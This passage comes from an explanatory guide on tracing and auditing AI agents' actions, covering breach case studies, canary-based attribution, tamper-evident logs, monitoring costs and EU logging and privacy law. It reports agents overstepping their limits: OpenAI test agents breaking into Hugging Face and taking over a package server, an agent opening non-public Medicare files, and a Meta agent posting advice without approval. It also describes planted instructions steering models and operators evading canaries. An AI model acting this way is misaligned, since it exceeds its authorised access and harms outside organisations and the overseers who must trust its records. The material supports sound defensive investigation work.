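The company's own evidence ends when the claim reaches the phone. The last entry might be a download in the file service's log. If the model runs on the phone, there may be no provider record (see *How can a company find which programs use AI model services?* on local models). Letting only company-managed devices open the files would prevent many of these cases, but it wouldn't help investigate one that had already happened.

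### Hugging Face and OpenAI: two investigations of one intrusion

An agent can also come from another organisation. In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and both companies had evidence of the break-in before either realised their cases were connected.

Hugging Face had good records of what the agents did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used analysis agents to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours instead of the usual days.

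Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another outside company.

Much of the evidence came from a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered logs that the agent had left on an outside code-testing machine. It reconstructed the actions from these logs, then matched them with its own platform logs. Without the agent's logs, the reconstruction would probably have been much less detailed.

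None of this identified the agent's owner. On 16 July Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the intrusion, or even whether a provider hosted it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July its monitoring software raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests on its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, but saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Three details then matched:

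- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the intrusion.
- The name of an OpenAI server had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account had come up there too.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the breach only because it asked for the credentials to be revoked. The agents were linked to OpenAI through things they had handled, not through any identity they presented. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

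OpenAI had correctly attributed suspicious activity earlier, but this hadn't led to the right decision. On 27 June, responders correctly traced a network-scanning alert to an ExploitGym test run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to an internal package server that agents had taken over, and the responders took the server offline. Test runs resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a pattern of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

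OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same credential for that package server, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. Shared accounts cause the same problem. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

The account of the June alert comes from OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

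### The Medicare portal: 84 days

Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but the Australian government didn't notice a breach in June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test had opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

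TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, its discovery to 11 August and the notification to 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to tell the government, 84 days in total. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

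The recorded date of the access depends on the time zone. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament put the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June local time would have searched the wrong day. The notification arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, so the delay was just under 83 days, and a one-day error would barely change that figure. The same error is a serious problem for anyone trying to match two organisations' logs.

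OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its records were detailed enough that it could describe the incident fairly specifically almost three months after it happened. According to the notification, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. ITPro adds that the non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

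The agent hadn't needed a private account or password, so the portal had no user name to log. A record of its requests might have shown which files it requested and when, but not that OpenAI was responsible. The government learned that from OpenAI's email, and it also relied on OpenAI for much of the evidence about what the agent had done.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it during a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, according to Information Age. The prime minister's office and several security bodies didn't hear of it until nine days after the email.

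Reports differ on how many other sites were involved. TechRadar names three more agencies that may have been affected. One is the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but according to the tabled documents, the agent tried to get non-public data there and failed.

In November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the incident. They include mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome such a law. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the review made 18 recommendations and called for clear deadlines for these reports. The government plans to introduce the legislation in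 2027. A deadline could shorten a delay like the 30 days between discovery and notification, but the 54 days before discovery depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own tests.

### A signal that the provider can search for

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to connect the affected organisation's evidence with the provider's. The organisation can observe an agent's actions but not the account behind them. The provider has the account and the text sent to the model, but can't observe what the agent does elsewhere. The paper's protocol puts a distinctive signal into content that the agent will read, so that the signal turns up in the provider's logs.

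Imagine that an unknown agent floods the appliance maker's support chat with refund requests. The protocol would work like this:

1. The appliance maker reports the problem to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which has a verified relationship with model providers.
2. The authorised party arranges for the next chat reply to contain a unique return number, RT-58K2-WQ, and notes when the agent receives it.
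3. It sends the number and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The search takes place inside the provider's systems, so the authorised party doesn't get to read unrelated conversations.
5. A provider that finds the number identifies the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or return the result for further investigation or legal process.

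The matching entries might look like this:

```
SUPPORT CHAT  16:20:05Z  visitor=guest-3318
              reply contains "RT-58K2-WQ"
PROVIDER      16:20:07Z  account=acct-20417  session=s-c41e
              model input contains "RT-58K2-WQ"
```

Getting the signal to the agent is simple when the agent comes to a chat or answers a phone. Otherwise, the authorised party has to predict where the agent will go next and place the signal there, along with a way to detect when the agent reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the party gets no evidence, but no one else is implicated.

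An exact string can get lost if speech recognition mishears it or an agent summarises a web page before sending it to the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use what they call *semantic canaries*, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood, a topic or the layout of a page. Many callers are angry, so a single property such as anger proves little. The authorised party secretly picks several properties at random from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them.

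### How well the signals worked

Exact strings survived very well when nobody tried to remove them. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had placed in conversations and every random identifier they had placed in server responses. On web pages, the result depended on how the agent extracted the text. The paper charts only the top eight of 30 signals. Simple extraction tools kept nearly all of those eight, and when a language model did the extraction, each still got through more than 60% of the time.

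For the semantic signals, they planted five properties in each item and tested three settings:

| Setting | Test material | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic 12-turn chats, about 180,000 of them unmarked | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | Public web pages, about 200,000 of them unmarked | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
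| Security exercises | An agent working on 15 web challenges, with 150 unmarked sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches are the main problem. If 100,000 conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would give the provider about 1,500 innocent candidates. The same number of web search sessions would give 10,600. A stricter rule for conversations, which planted nine properties and required six, reduced false matches to 0.20% but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. It would still leave about 200 innocent conversations beside the right one. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for human review, and it would be a poor basis for suspending an account automatically.

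The web and security figures may also be too favourable. In both settings, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyse, and no test compared items of equal length.

An operator who deliberately alters incoming text is harder to trace. General rephrasing reduced recovery in conversations from 96.4% to 83.1%, and recovery fell to 19.2% in a test where the altering program knew the full list of properties. In that same test, recovery stayed much higher for web pages, at 93.9%. Chocron and colleagues argue that this kind of alteration also damages the agent's work. In a separate test with nine planted properties, it removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from messages. But they acknowledge that they measured this damage under different settings, so these figures don't show how much damage accompanied the drop to 19.2%.

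### What the provider has to keep and do

The protocol applies only to agents that use a hosted model. The provider has to keep each model call's text, time, session and account until the request arrives, and it has to cooperate honestly. A provider that has agreed to retain no data might have nothing to search. Since nobody knows in advance which provider an agent uses, searching only the largest providers could miss the right one.

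Finding the account may not show who initiated the action. If the agent is a feature inside a supplier's software, the account belongs to the supplier, which then has to work out which of its customers was using the agent. If the account belongs to the appliance maker, the appliance maker still needs its session records to establish whether the analyst asked for the action.

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted long enough for someone to plant a signal. But the protocol assumes that each session can be traced to a customer's account, and these agents came from an internal test at OpenAI, so OpenAI would have had to include its own test runs in the search. Chocron and colleagues use the incident to motivate their work, but they didn't test the protocol on a commercial provider's logs.

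In the Medicare case, nobody in the government knew there was an agent to trace. A planted signal wouldn't have changed that, but the same kind of string could help after the provider has found the problem. If the portal had put a unique reference in every response and logged it, OpenAI's notification could have included the references the agent received. Services Australia could then have found the exact requests in its own logs and checked OpenAI's account of what the agent had opened.

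## Can the records be trusted and reviewed?

Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI's records to learn what OpenAI's agent had done. The appliance maker has a similar but smaller problem if its best evidence comes from desk-assistant itself. Many agents save each session in a file on the user's laptop, so an investigator will probably open that file first.

The agent's own program writes the session file, so if a fault makes the program skip a tool call, the file won't show it. The program runs under the analyst's account, which normally has the right to change the file. The analyst could therefore edit it, and so could the assistant if it has a tool for writing files or running commands. A planted instruction might cause the assistant to alter the record of the complaint that contained it. Most session files are presumably accurate, because nobody has a reason to change them. But if the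 analyst denies asking for the addresses, the file can't settle the dispute, because both she and the assistant could have rewritten it.

### Getting the records off the laptop

The usual protection is to forward each entry to separate storage as soon as the program writes it. The laptop should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them, and the people who run the assistant shouldn't administer the storage. Someone who takes control of the laptop at 09:20 can then falsify later entries but can't alter the 09:15 entry for the email.

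If the program forwards entries once a minute, the records of up to a minute of work exist only on the laptop, and a laptop without a connection may hold hours of them. Numbering the entries lets the storage system detect a missing one, for example when 14 and 16 arrive without 15. Entries can also go missing without tampering, as when a full queue made PayPal's gateway lose usage records.

Separate storage doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that only accepts additions can reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator if the same organisation runs everything. Relying on that trust is usually acceptable for an internal investigation, but it may not be if the company dismisses the analyst and she challenges the evidence.

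### A hash chain with three entries

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the code completely, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, computes each hash from three things:

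```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, content of entry n )
```

For three entries from the complaints task, the chain might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
n  content                                   previous  own hash
1  read_file door-hinge-0412.docx            0000      a41f
2  read_file refund-disputes.xlsx            a41f      7c9e
3  send_mail sales@hinge-supplier.example    7c9e      e03b
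```

Suppose someone changes entry 2 so that it names a harmless file. The entry no longer hashes to 7c9e, so a program that recomputes the chain from the start reports a break at entry 2. If the person also replaces 7c9e with the correct hash, the break moves to entry 3, which still has 7c9e as its previous hash. If the person then recomputes entry 3, the chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in e03b.

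The protection therefore depends on a copy of e03b that the person can't reach. *aiAuthZ* lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage, and acknowledges that without such a copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. The copy also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of the chain. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 7c9e instead of e03b.

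The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a version that protects the entries a computer wrote before an intruder took it over. A newer use is between companies: in *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) presents an open-source tool that lets a vendor keep its agent's audit log while the customer verifies the chain. This protects against tampering by the vendor only if someone else holds the latest hash.

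A company can design a chain that allows personal data to be deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the row hashes cover a digest (itself a hash) of the content instead of the stored text. The system can therefore erase the text of an old entry and keep the chain intact, along with proof that the tool call took place and what the system decided about it. The erasure is less complete for short, predictable values. If a digest covers only a phone number, someone could recover the number by hashing every possible one until they find a match, unless the system mixes a secret into the digest.

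### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects the entries a program wrote, but it can't show whether the program left any out. If desk-assistant had never logged the read of the refund spreadsheet, the chain would still link the other entries correctly and pass every check.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's program kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The hash chain's result is expected, because the chain covers only what the program has already written. The outside log's result is harder to generalise from, because outside logs can have gaps too. The MCP gateway, for example, would miss thirteen of the analyst's fifteen tool calls.

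Vendors who promise a "tamper-proof" log often blur the distinction between a log that hasn't been altered and one that is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes another chained log for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

A log is therefore better at disproving a claim than at supporting one. Suppose the appliance maker claims that desk-assistant opened only files it had permission to open. One authentic entry showing that it opened a forbidden file, together with a complete list of its permissions, would refute this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires support for such a claim to come from independent records that would have shown any violation. Here that means the file server's own log, which is sufficient only if the assistant had no other way to reach the files.

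### The OpenClaw study

How much an investigator can recover from a computer varies by agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and carries them out on the user's machine. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual Linux computer, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to find which files had changed. They also read the source code to work out what the files meant.

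The session transcripts were the richest source. They contained the user's messages and each tool call with its arguments and result, linked by an identifier. Other files held earlier versions of the settings, the assistant's notes about its user, and scheduled jobs with their run history. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so an investigator can still read it. Other agents leave much less. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, recovered no structured record of tool calls.

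OpenClaw also writes a runtime log in a different folder. If a tool call appears in this log but not in the transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript. This comparison works only for a short time, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours each time it starts. An investigator should therefore copy the logs before restarting the program. Since the same program writes both records, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a file server's log.

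The transcripts can mislead an investigator about who gave an instruction. OpenClaw can hand part of a task to a helper agent, and the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". Searching for that label would therefore turn up requests the person never made. The transcripts can also contain text the person never saw, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final answer and leaves out tool details. A warning in a tool result is therefore poor evidence that the person saw and ignored it.

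Repeating a task didn't reliably produce the same traces, even when Gruber and Hilgert kept everything they could constant. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of regular tasks, so an investigator who checked only the scheduled jobs could miss it. The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and leaves out memory and network traffic. The file locations may soon be out of date, but the advice on how to read the transcripts should stay useful for longer.

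### From instructed to autonomous

Once the investigator has a timeline, she has to decide how closely each action followed from the user's request. Gruber and Hilgert propose four categories. Applied to the complaints task, they might look like this:

| Action | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing a summary to the supplier | Directly instructed | The analyst asked for it |
| Choosing the sales inbox | Interpretively derived | "The supplier" fitted two contacts |
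| Scheduling a weekly repeat that nobody requested (invented) | Autonomously initiated | No request or standing job led to it |
| Including home addresses, if the session text is missing | Indeterminate | Several explanations fit |

The scale is more useful than a choice between "the user did it" and "the AI did it", since most of the disputed actions in an ordinary task are interpretations. The last category also gives investigators a legitimate way to report that the evidence is insufficient. But the scale has no obvious place for actions that follow a planted instruction from someone other than the user, so I would add a fifth category for them. Gruber and Hilgert also don't report testing whether two investigators would classify the same action the same way.

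In March 2026, an AI agent's action and a person's combined to cause a security incident at Meta. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which broke the story, reports that a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted advice there without the engineer's approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee acted on the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data for over two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and said that "no user data was mishandled".

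Srikumar and Nguyen summarize this as an agent exposing the data, but an employee made the change that opened it. The agent arguably posted its advice autonomously, since the engineer had asked for an analysis and not for a reply. An access log that named the employee would be correct, but an investigator who stopped there would miss the agent's bad advice. She would find it only by asking the employee or searching the forum, and she would then need the agent's session record to establish that the engineer hadn't approved the post.

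### The model's stated reason

Suppose the transcript of the complaints task shows that the model wrote "The refund file may mention hinge faults, so I will include it" just before it opened the spreadsheet. This is good evidence that the model wrote that sentence at that moment, but not that the reasoning in it caused what the model did next. No current log can record how a model made its decision, although TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends that logs do so.

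The stored reasoning is incomplete because OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns, and the providers of several leading models return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the customer can't read. Even complete reasoning may leave out what mattered. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations, some by the providers themselves, in which models frequently failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. If a planted line in a complaint had steered the model towards the refund file, it could still have given the innocent reason about hinge faults. Asking the assistant about it the next day only produces a new answer to a different prompt.

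The stated reason is still a useful lead. If it quotes a complaint, the investigator knows which complaint to open. She could run copies of the task many times, with and without the suspicious line, in a test system that can't send mail. If the model included home addresses in 40 of 50 runs with the line and in 1 of 50 without it, the line would be a likely cause, though the test wouldn't prove what happened in the original run.

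### How much text to keep

All this assumes the company has kept the text. Agents resend the conversation with each request, so storing every request in full means storing most of the text many times.

Take an illustrative company with 20,000 agent sessions a day and 50 model calls per session. If a conversation grows steadily to 400 KB, the average request is about 200 KB:

| | Every request in full | New text only |
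|---|---|---|
| One session | 50 × 200 KB = 10 MB | 400 KB |
| One day | 200 GB | 8 GB |
| 183 days | 36.6 TB | About 1.5 TB |

The two archives can hold the same information, although one is 25 times larger. (The legal side of how long to keep it comes up under *What do record-keeping and privacy law require?*)

Codex and OpenClaw sometimes replace a long history with a summary. If the archive saves only new text and doesn't record when this happened and what the summary contained, the investigator will reconstruct a prompt that the model never received. Storing a hash of each full request as well would expose the error, because the reconstruction's hash wouldn't match. At 32 bytes each, the million hashes a day would add only 32 MB.

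Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and advise companies not to capture every tool call. But leaving out tool calls is a mistake for attribution, because no other record shows as directly what the model requested. These records can also be small. The one for the analyst's email to the supplier takes up less than 4 KB. Their concern about cost applies more to processing than to storage, because many SIEM products charge by the volume of data they take in. A company can keep the bulky text in cheaper storage and send only the tool calls and identifiers to the SIEM.

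### Who reads 20,000 sessions?

If a person needed five minutes per session, reading a day's records would take about 1,670 hours, a day's work for more than 200 full-time staff. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, reports that people who run such systems share this concern. The problems it lists are logs scattered across different systems, the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff and human review that can't keep up with rapid rollouts. Its open questions include how to combine automated monitoring with human checks.

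The report is a list of practitioners' concerns, so it doesn't show how common or severe each one is. Its attendance figures are also inconsistent, since it gives a total of over 250 but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It is still useful evidence that experienced people don't think anyone has solved this.

Sampling is one way to reduce the reading. Two or three reviewers could read a random 1% of the sessions, or 200 a day. If one session in 1,000 sent customer data to the wrong place, they would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one case on a given day, and 63% over five days. Random samples are good for discovering habits that nobody thought to look for, but any particular session has a 99% chance of going unread.

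The company should record every agent session, though, even if people review only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen describe network monitoring that logs one in every 1,000 packets, which works for measuring traffic. But a company that logged one agent session in 1,000 would almost certainly have no record of the complaints task when the customer phoned.

Rules can check every session using little computing power. One rule could flag any session in which an agent read a file labelled "Confidential" and then wrote to an outside address, and another could flag file reads that have no matching agent record. A reviewer can easily understand why a rule fired, but rules miss behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing them.

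Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more monitoring than one that summarises meeting notes. This is sensible, but the files and tools an agent can reach are probably a better guide to risk than its job description. The complaints task would also have been described as a harmless summary, yet a spreadsheet and an outside recipient made it risky.

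### Review by another model

A second model can read every session and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This takes computing time, which a company can reduce by checking in two stages. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations originally added 23% to the computing cost. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged.

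Those are figures for cost, and they don't show how many violations the cheaper arrangement misses. The trials of AgentSight and AgentLoupe also left their model reviewers' false alarm rates unmeasured. An invented example shows why the error rates matter. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 sessions are harmful. The light check catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the rest, and the expensive check then catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

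```
                  harmful    harmless
all sessions         20       19,980
after light check    18          999
after second check   16           20
```

People would get about 36 alerts a day, nearly half of them correct. This is far better than the large number of false alerts in the earlier DLP example, but four harmful sessions a day would go unflagged. The heavier check cannot recover two of those because the light check missed them. The result would also be worse if both models tended to make the same mistakes.

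A planted instruction could cause such a shared mistake. To reduce the risk, the company could show the reviewer only the analyst's request and the tool calls, without the text that the tools returned. This would keep most planted text away from the reviewer. The reviewer could still notice that an email contained addresses nobody had asked for, but it couldn't find the complaint that caused the problem, so a person would have to look for it.

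People still have to judge the remaining alerts. Security analysts already face thousands a day, many of them false, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, who also cite a burnout rate of 71%. That figure is for security work in general, so it doesn't measure how much agents would add. The kind of judgement required may be a bigger problem than the number of alerts. A security analyst can confirm that the summary contained home addresses, but someone in the complaints department has to say whether the supplier needed those addresses to deliver replacement hinges.

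Someone also has to act on the answer. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. OpenAI's staff traced the June alert correctly but saw no need to stop the test run. Whoever reviews desk-assistant's alerts should therefore have the authority to pause the agent and hold its outgoing mail, and should know when to use that authority before the first alert arrives.

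## What do record-keeping and privacy law require?

A reviewer who opens one of desk-assistant's sessions reads what the analyst typed and what customers wrote in their complaints. If the appliance maker is based in Lyon, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 may require it to keep records of what the assistant did, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much of the analyst's and customers' text it may collect and how long it may keep it.

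### Logging duties in the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. The Act places some of these duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it. The maker of desk-assistant would be a provider even if it rented its model from another company.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
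|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the logs for at least six months |
| Article 26(7) | Deployer that is an employer | Informing workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at work |

Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, and data protection law overrides both where it requires something else. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to believe the system presents a risk must suspend the system.

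The Act leaves the content of the log largely open. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system's operation and the system after its sale. Only remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, have a list of minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record.

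Article 12 therefore doesn't explicitly require a log to separate the assistant's actions from the analyst's. A regulator could reasonably read that duty into it, because a log that records everything under m.terhune does little to help identify a risk the assistant created. But this is an interpretation, and the article doesn't apply yet.

The GitHub and Claude audit logs described earlier go back only 180 days, slightly short of the six-month minimum (181 to 184 days). If either were the only log of a high-risk system, the employer would have to export entries before they disappeared to meet the minimum.

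### Why most office assistants aren't high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, sets out the entries on managing workers. They cover decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal; the allocation of tasks based on individual behaviour or traits; and the monitoring or evaluation of performance. Annex III also lists hiring.

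The European Commission has drafted examples of workplace tools that are high-risk and tools that are not. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to workers with good punctuality and ratings is high-risk, as is a tool that allocates a law firm's cases partly by how quickly associates answer email. Software that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to a wrong route is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. Desk booking and travel planning tools are not high-risk either.

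Summarising complaints for a supplier is much closer to tracking parcels than to allocating shifts. The same is true of most drafting, searching and programming, so many office assistants fall outside the Act's logging duty.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. A strict reading could cover many assistants sold as suitable for any task. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission published this version for comment in May 2026.

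The employer can also change the system's classification. Suppose r.osei's manager starts using desk-assistant to rank the warranty staff by the number of claims they settle. If this changes the system's intended purpose, the company takes on the provider's duties, including ensuring that the system can log events. It is unclear whether a single request would be enough to change the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this question. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

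A tool for reviewing the assistant's logs could itself be high-risk. A model that flags emails containing home addresses resembles the parcel tracker, since it looks for faulty transfers. Using the same model to score employees on how carelessly they prompt would be monitoring and evaluating their behaviour. Annex III has exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, but Faegre Drinker notes that they don't cover a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability.

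### New dates, and standards that are late

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes the workplace uses, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, before the original deadline. As of December 2026, therefore, no employer yet has a duty under Article 26 to keep an assistant's logs.

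If a provider puts an Annex III system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The design-change condition matters a great deal for AI assistants because vendors update them every few weeks, and the Omnibus doesn't specify which updates are significant.

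The European Parliament and Council cited delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a draft in 2025. The finished standard could settle which fields a log should have. Providers that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with Article 12 only if the EU also listed the standard in its Official Journal.

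### GDPR limits on monitoring employees

The GDPR already applies, whether or not an assistant is high-risk. A log that names m.terhune contains her personal data, and the text of the complaints contains the customers'. Canale and Soulis, who had to consider these rules for their own detector, list the main steps for an employer:

1. It needs a lawful basis. For monitoring company systems this is usually the employer's *legitimate interest* in security. Consent rarely works, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer.
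2. It may collect only what is necessary for the purpose. If tool calls and file names are enough to trace a leak, storing every prompt is hard to justify.
3. It has to inform employees when it collects the data.
4. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, it must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, which examines whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume they need one for a sensor that checks every laptop every hour.

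Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates, but it doesn't require those logs to contain prompts, and data protection law takes precedence over it. Article 26 is therefore a weak reason to keep everything. A company can satisfy both laws with a log that records actions and leaves out most of the text.

A company that notifies workers under the AI Act must still notify them under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, it informs employees that they will be subject to a high-risk system, while under the GDPR it has to explain what it records about them and why.

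### Why prompts are more sensitive than connection records

These two invented entries describe the same minute of work:

```
PROXY   11:42:08  user=m.terhune  host=api.model-provider.example
        sent=9 KB
PROMPT  11:42:08  user=m.terhune
        "I start treatment on Thursday and don't want my team
         to know. Reword this absence note so it sounds routine."
```

A recorded prompt can reveal that an analyst is ill and hiding it from her colleagues, when the proxy entry shows just that she used an AI service. Under the GDPR, processing health data requires a legal justification in addition to a legitimate interest, and a company that records every prompt will collect such data without looking for it. Recorded prompts also preserve drafts that employees decided not to send, and they can include personal data about customers who don't know about the assistant.

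In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that monitoring the content of messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow. A company had recorded an engineer's chat messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using its computers privately. He knew that private use was banned, but the company hadn't told him beforehand that it might read his messages. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy.

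Connection records still pose a privacy risk. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their detector builds a timeline of when each person works with an agent, even though it never reads content. An optional report lists only tools and laptops, but a laptop usually belongs to one person, so they advise companies to treat that report as personal data too.

### A French works council

In France, an employer must tell an employee about a device before using it to collect personal information about her. Canale and Soulis add that a company with at least fifty employees must inform and consult its works council, the CSE, before introducing a way to monitor their activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

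Turning on the export of session transcripts would probably require the appliance maker to hold a consultation. The company may want the export only to investigate agents, but it would also let managers read what each employee asked and when. The authority's position, applied to prompts, suggests that reading all of them continuously would be hard to defend if tool-call records and occasional access to the text would serve the same purpose.

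The company has to consult the council, but the council can't veto the monitoring. A company that starts before the council gives its opinion still risks a court order. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had started to pilot before the consultation was complete.

National rules of this kind will remain after the AI Act's duties take effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes a clause that allows laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection.

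### US rules for hospitals and brokers

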